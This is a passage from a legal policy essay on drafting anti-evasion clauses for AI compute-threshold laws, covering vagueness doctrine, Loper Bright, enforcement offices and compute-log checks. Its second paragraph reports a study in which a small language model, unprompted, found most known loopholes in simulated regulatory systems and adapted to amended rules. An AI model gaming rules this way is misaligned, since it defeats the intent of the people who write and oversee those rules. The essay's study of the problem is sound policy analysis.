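Kaplow's argument that rules suit common situations and standards suit rare ones needs adjusting for people who plan around the law. David Weisbach adjusted it for tax in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A transaction may be rare when the legislature writes a rule, but it becomes common once lawyers notice that the rule treats it favourably. The legislature then has to add an exception, and lawyers look for a gap in the exception. If a standard covers unusual transactions, the legislature can leave them out of the rules and keep the rules simpler.

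AI may strengthen this argument by making gaps easier to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues gave a fairly small language model goals to pursue in simulations of past regulatory systems. The model rediscovered about 61 per cent of the known loopholes without being told to look for them. When the researchers amended the rules, it adapted to the new wording. A simulation is easier to exploit than a real regulator, but the result fits the pattern Weisbach described.

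Critics of uncertain standards worry about their effect on honest people. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that uncertainty can make people comply too much or too little, depending on how much changing their behaviour reduces their risk. Suppose a developer plans a genuine sale of a half-trained model. Its lawyers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a court will mistake the sale for a sham and impose a $40 million fine, so the expected fine is $8 million. If a more cautious structure costs $3 million and cuts the chance to 5 per cent, the expected fine falls to $2 million. The developer will pay for the change even though its original plan was lawful.

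If the cautious structure only cuts the chance to 18 per cent, the developer saves $800,000 on average, so it will not spend $3 million. A developer planning a sham would make the same calculation, so a very vague standard can fail to deter it.

Weisbach argued that tax planning produces nothing of value to society, so little is lost if the law deters people from it. This argument is less convincing for AI, because companies share engineers, sell models and combine small ones for good reasons, and the public benefits from much of this work. The more of it a clause covers, the more harm the clause's uncertainty does. A standard that covers only dividing or transferring a training run puts much less useful work at risk than one that covers any arrangement a regulator finds abusive.

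### Fair notice and penal clauses

American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, but they are more lenient with economic regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a licence to sell items designed or marketed for use with illegal drugs, and a shop challenged the wording. The Supreme Court upheld the law, explaining that it tolerates more vagueness where penalties are civil, where the law requires intent, and where a business can ask the authorities what a rule means. An AI clause with civil fines, an intent requirement for punishment and a system of advance rulings would have all three advantages.

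An agency also has to give notice of its interpretation before it punishes anyone. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against television networks because the broadcasting regulator had changed its policy on brief indecency after the programmes went out. Tax practice is less strict about notice. In *Patel*, as Gavioli points out, the government argued that the doctrine justified disallowing the deductions only after the taxpayer had gone to court. An AI statute should require the regulator to state in its first formal notice which arrangement it considers a sham and why, so that the developer can respond or settle early.

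Courts read penal clauses narrowly. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), a man had failed to file five annual reports covering his foreign bank accounts. The government counted each account as a separate violation and demanded $2.72 million. The Supreme Court held that each missing report was one violation, which reduced the penalty to $50,000. Justice Gorsuch relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves doubts about a penalty in the defendant's favour.

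The same question will arise under California's SB 53, which sets a maximum fine per violation. If a developer releases one model without a safety framework and sells it for 100 days, the state might claim one violation or 100. A court that followed *Bittner* would look for the answer in the statute, so a drafter who intends daily fines should specify them there.

EU law draws a similar line between punishment and correction. In *Emsland-Stärke*, the court held that an exporter could have to repay a subsidy even without a clear provision requiring it, because repayment was not a penalty. A fine for a sham arrangement would certainly need a clear legal basis. Applying a law's ordinary duties to the arrangement resembles repayment, though a developer could object that it had received nothing to repay.

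### Less deference to agencies

Until 2024, US federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, but they must decide for themselves what the statute means. If a federal law applied to anyone who "trained" a model, an agency could no longer rely on its own guidance to extend the law to the person who directed the training.

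*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists this change among the obstacles to updating definitions, along with the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The paper also notes that some legal challenges that can defeat a regulation cannot be used against a statute.

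A drafter should therefore put the main concepts in the statute and expressly authorise the agency to define the details. *Loper Bright* recognises that Congress can delegate this authority. A clause providing that the agency "shall specify by rule how to count training operations" is much safer than one that doesn't mention counting. These limits apply to federal agencies. State courts have their own rules, and California's courts already interpreted statutes independently while giving some weight to an agency's expertise.

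In a second 2024 decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that the SEC must seek civil penalties for fraud in court, where the defendant can have a jury, rather than impose them itself. A federal fine for concealing a training arrangement is much like a penalty for fraud, so an AI regulator would probably have to go to court too. That would protect developers and add to the delay.

### Who would enforce an AI clause

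Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, while developers report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. General state law lets the attorney general subpoena records in an investigation. But SB 53 does not require developers to keep training logs, so a developer that stays just below the threshold may have little to hand over. Neither office seems to have published a staff count or budget for enforcing the act.

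Both offices will also have to compete for experts. By the time Carnegie published its guide to SB 53, one contributor had joined the Office of Emergency Services and two others had moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the affiliations Ziosi and colleagues list.

**New York.** The amended RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department has long demanded records from large companies, and it funds much of its work by charging the firms it supervises. The new office can make rules and collect disclosure statements, but the state's attorney general must sue to obtain the main penalties. New York does not appear to have announced how many people the office will employ.

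**The European Union.** The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many worked on research funding and other policy. Its powers are the strongest of the three. It can demand documents, test a model itself, request access to the source code, and fine a provider that refuses. Providers of general-purpose models must also document how much compute they used, even below the threshold for systemic risk, so the office can request those records when it suspects that a developer has split a training run. The main exception is for open-source models. CSIS found that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, so the office also has more to enforce than the states do.

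President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the possibility of withholding some federal funds. If either of the two states sues over a contested anti-evasion clause, its lawyers may have to defend the whole statute at the same time.

Better records would help all three enforcers. A statute could require anyone who trains a model above a quarter of the threshold to keep a log of the chips used, the hours they ran and who directed the work, for five years. The regulator could check the log against a data centre's invoices. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^25 operations on H100 chips, each of which performs about 4 × 10^14 per second:

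(9 × 10^25) ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 62.5 million chip-hours

If the data centre billed the developer for 80 million hours, the difference is enough to bring the total to about 1.15 × 10^26. The developer may have used the extra hours for experiments or another model, but it would have to show which.

### Evidence and cost, tool by tool

The tools differ most in who has to do the work. The table assumes that the developer keeps the training logs just described.

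| Tool | Evidence needed | Who gathers it | Cost to firms that avoided nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of effect and purpose | Contracts, control over training and release, reasons for the deal | Agency lawyers and engineers | Recording the reasons for every sale or transfer of a partly trained model |
| General rule with a panel | The same, plus expert views on normal practice | Agency, then outside engineers | Doubt about unusual designs, and weeks of argument if the agency objects |
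| Rule that counts split models together | Training plans, logs and product design | Agency engineers | Duties for some developers that combine models to save money |
| Ban on wilful evasion | Messages and witnesses that show intent or recklessness | Agency investigators | Mostly legal advice |
| Consolidation | Who directs training, and each company's revenue | Companies and their auditors | Yearly figures from every partner or joint venture near the threshold |
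| Capability trigger | Test scores with their margin of error | Agency testers, with developers paying for retests | Duties or further tests for models slightly below the reference score |
| Notices and advance rulings | Short forms and contracts | Developers | A form for each run or transfer covered, and possible attention from the agency |

Tax practice suggests what records an honest company would need under the first tool. Gavioli advises companies that lend to their own affiliates to compare the terms with what an outside lender would offer, actually pay the interest and have the board approve the loan in the usual way. The manufacturer Illinois Tool Works defeated the IRS with well-documented loans of this kind. An AI group that moves models between affiliates would need similar records, which cost little to compile at the time and much more for lawyers to reconstruct years later.

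Developers might also fear that filing a notice with an AI agency will lead to an investigation or a penalty. Hani and Tebbs warn that a detailed tax disclosure may attract an extensive audit, and expose the taxpayer to the penalty, even for a transaction that the IRS could not reasonably challenge. The AI agency could reduce that fear by publishing how many notices led to an investigation.

Notices and contested cases about purpose would draw on the same staff. If a hypothetical agency received 30 notices a year and one person spent two weeks on each, the notices would take 60 weeks of work, or a little more than one full-time employee. If a contested case occupied five people for two years, it would take ten person-years. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, who also have models to test, so it could hardly run more than one or two such cases at once.
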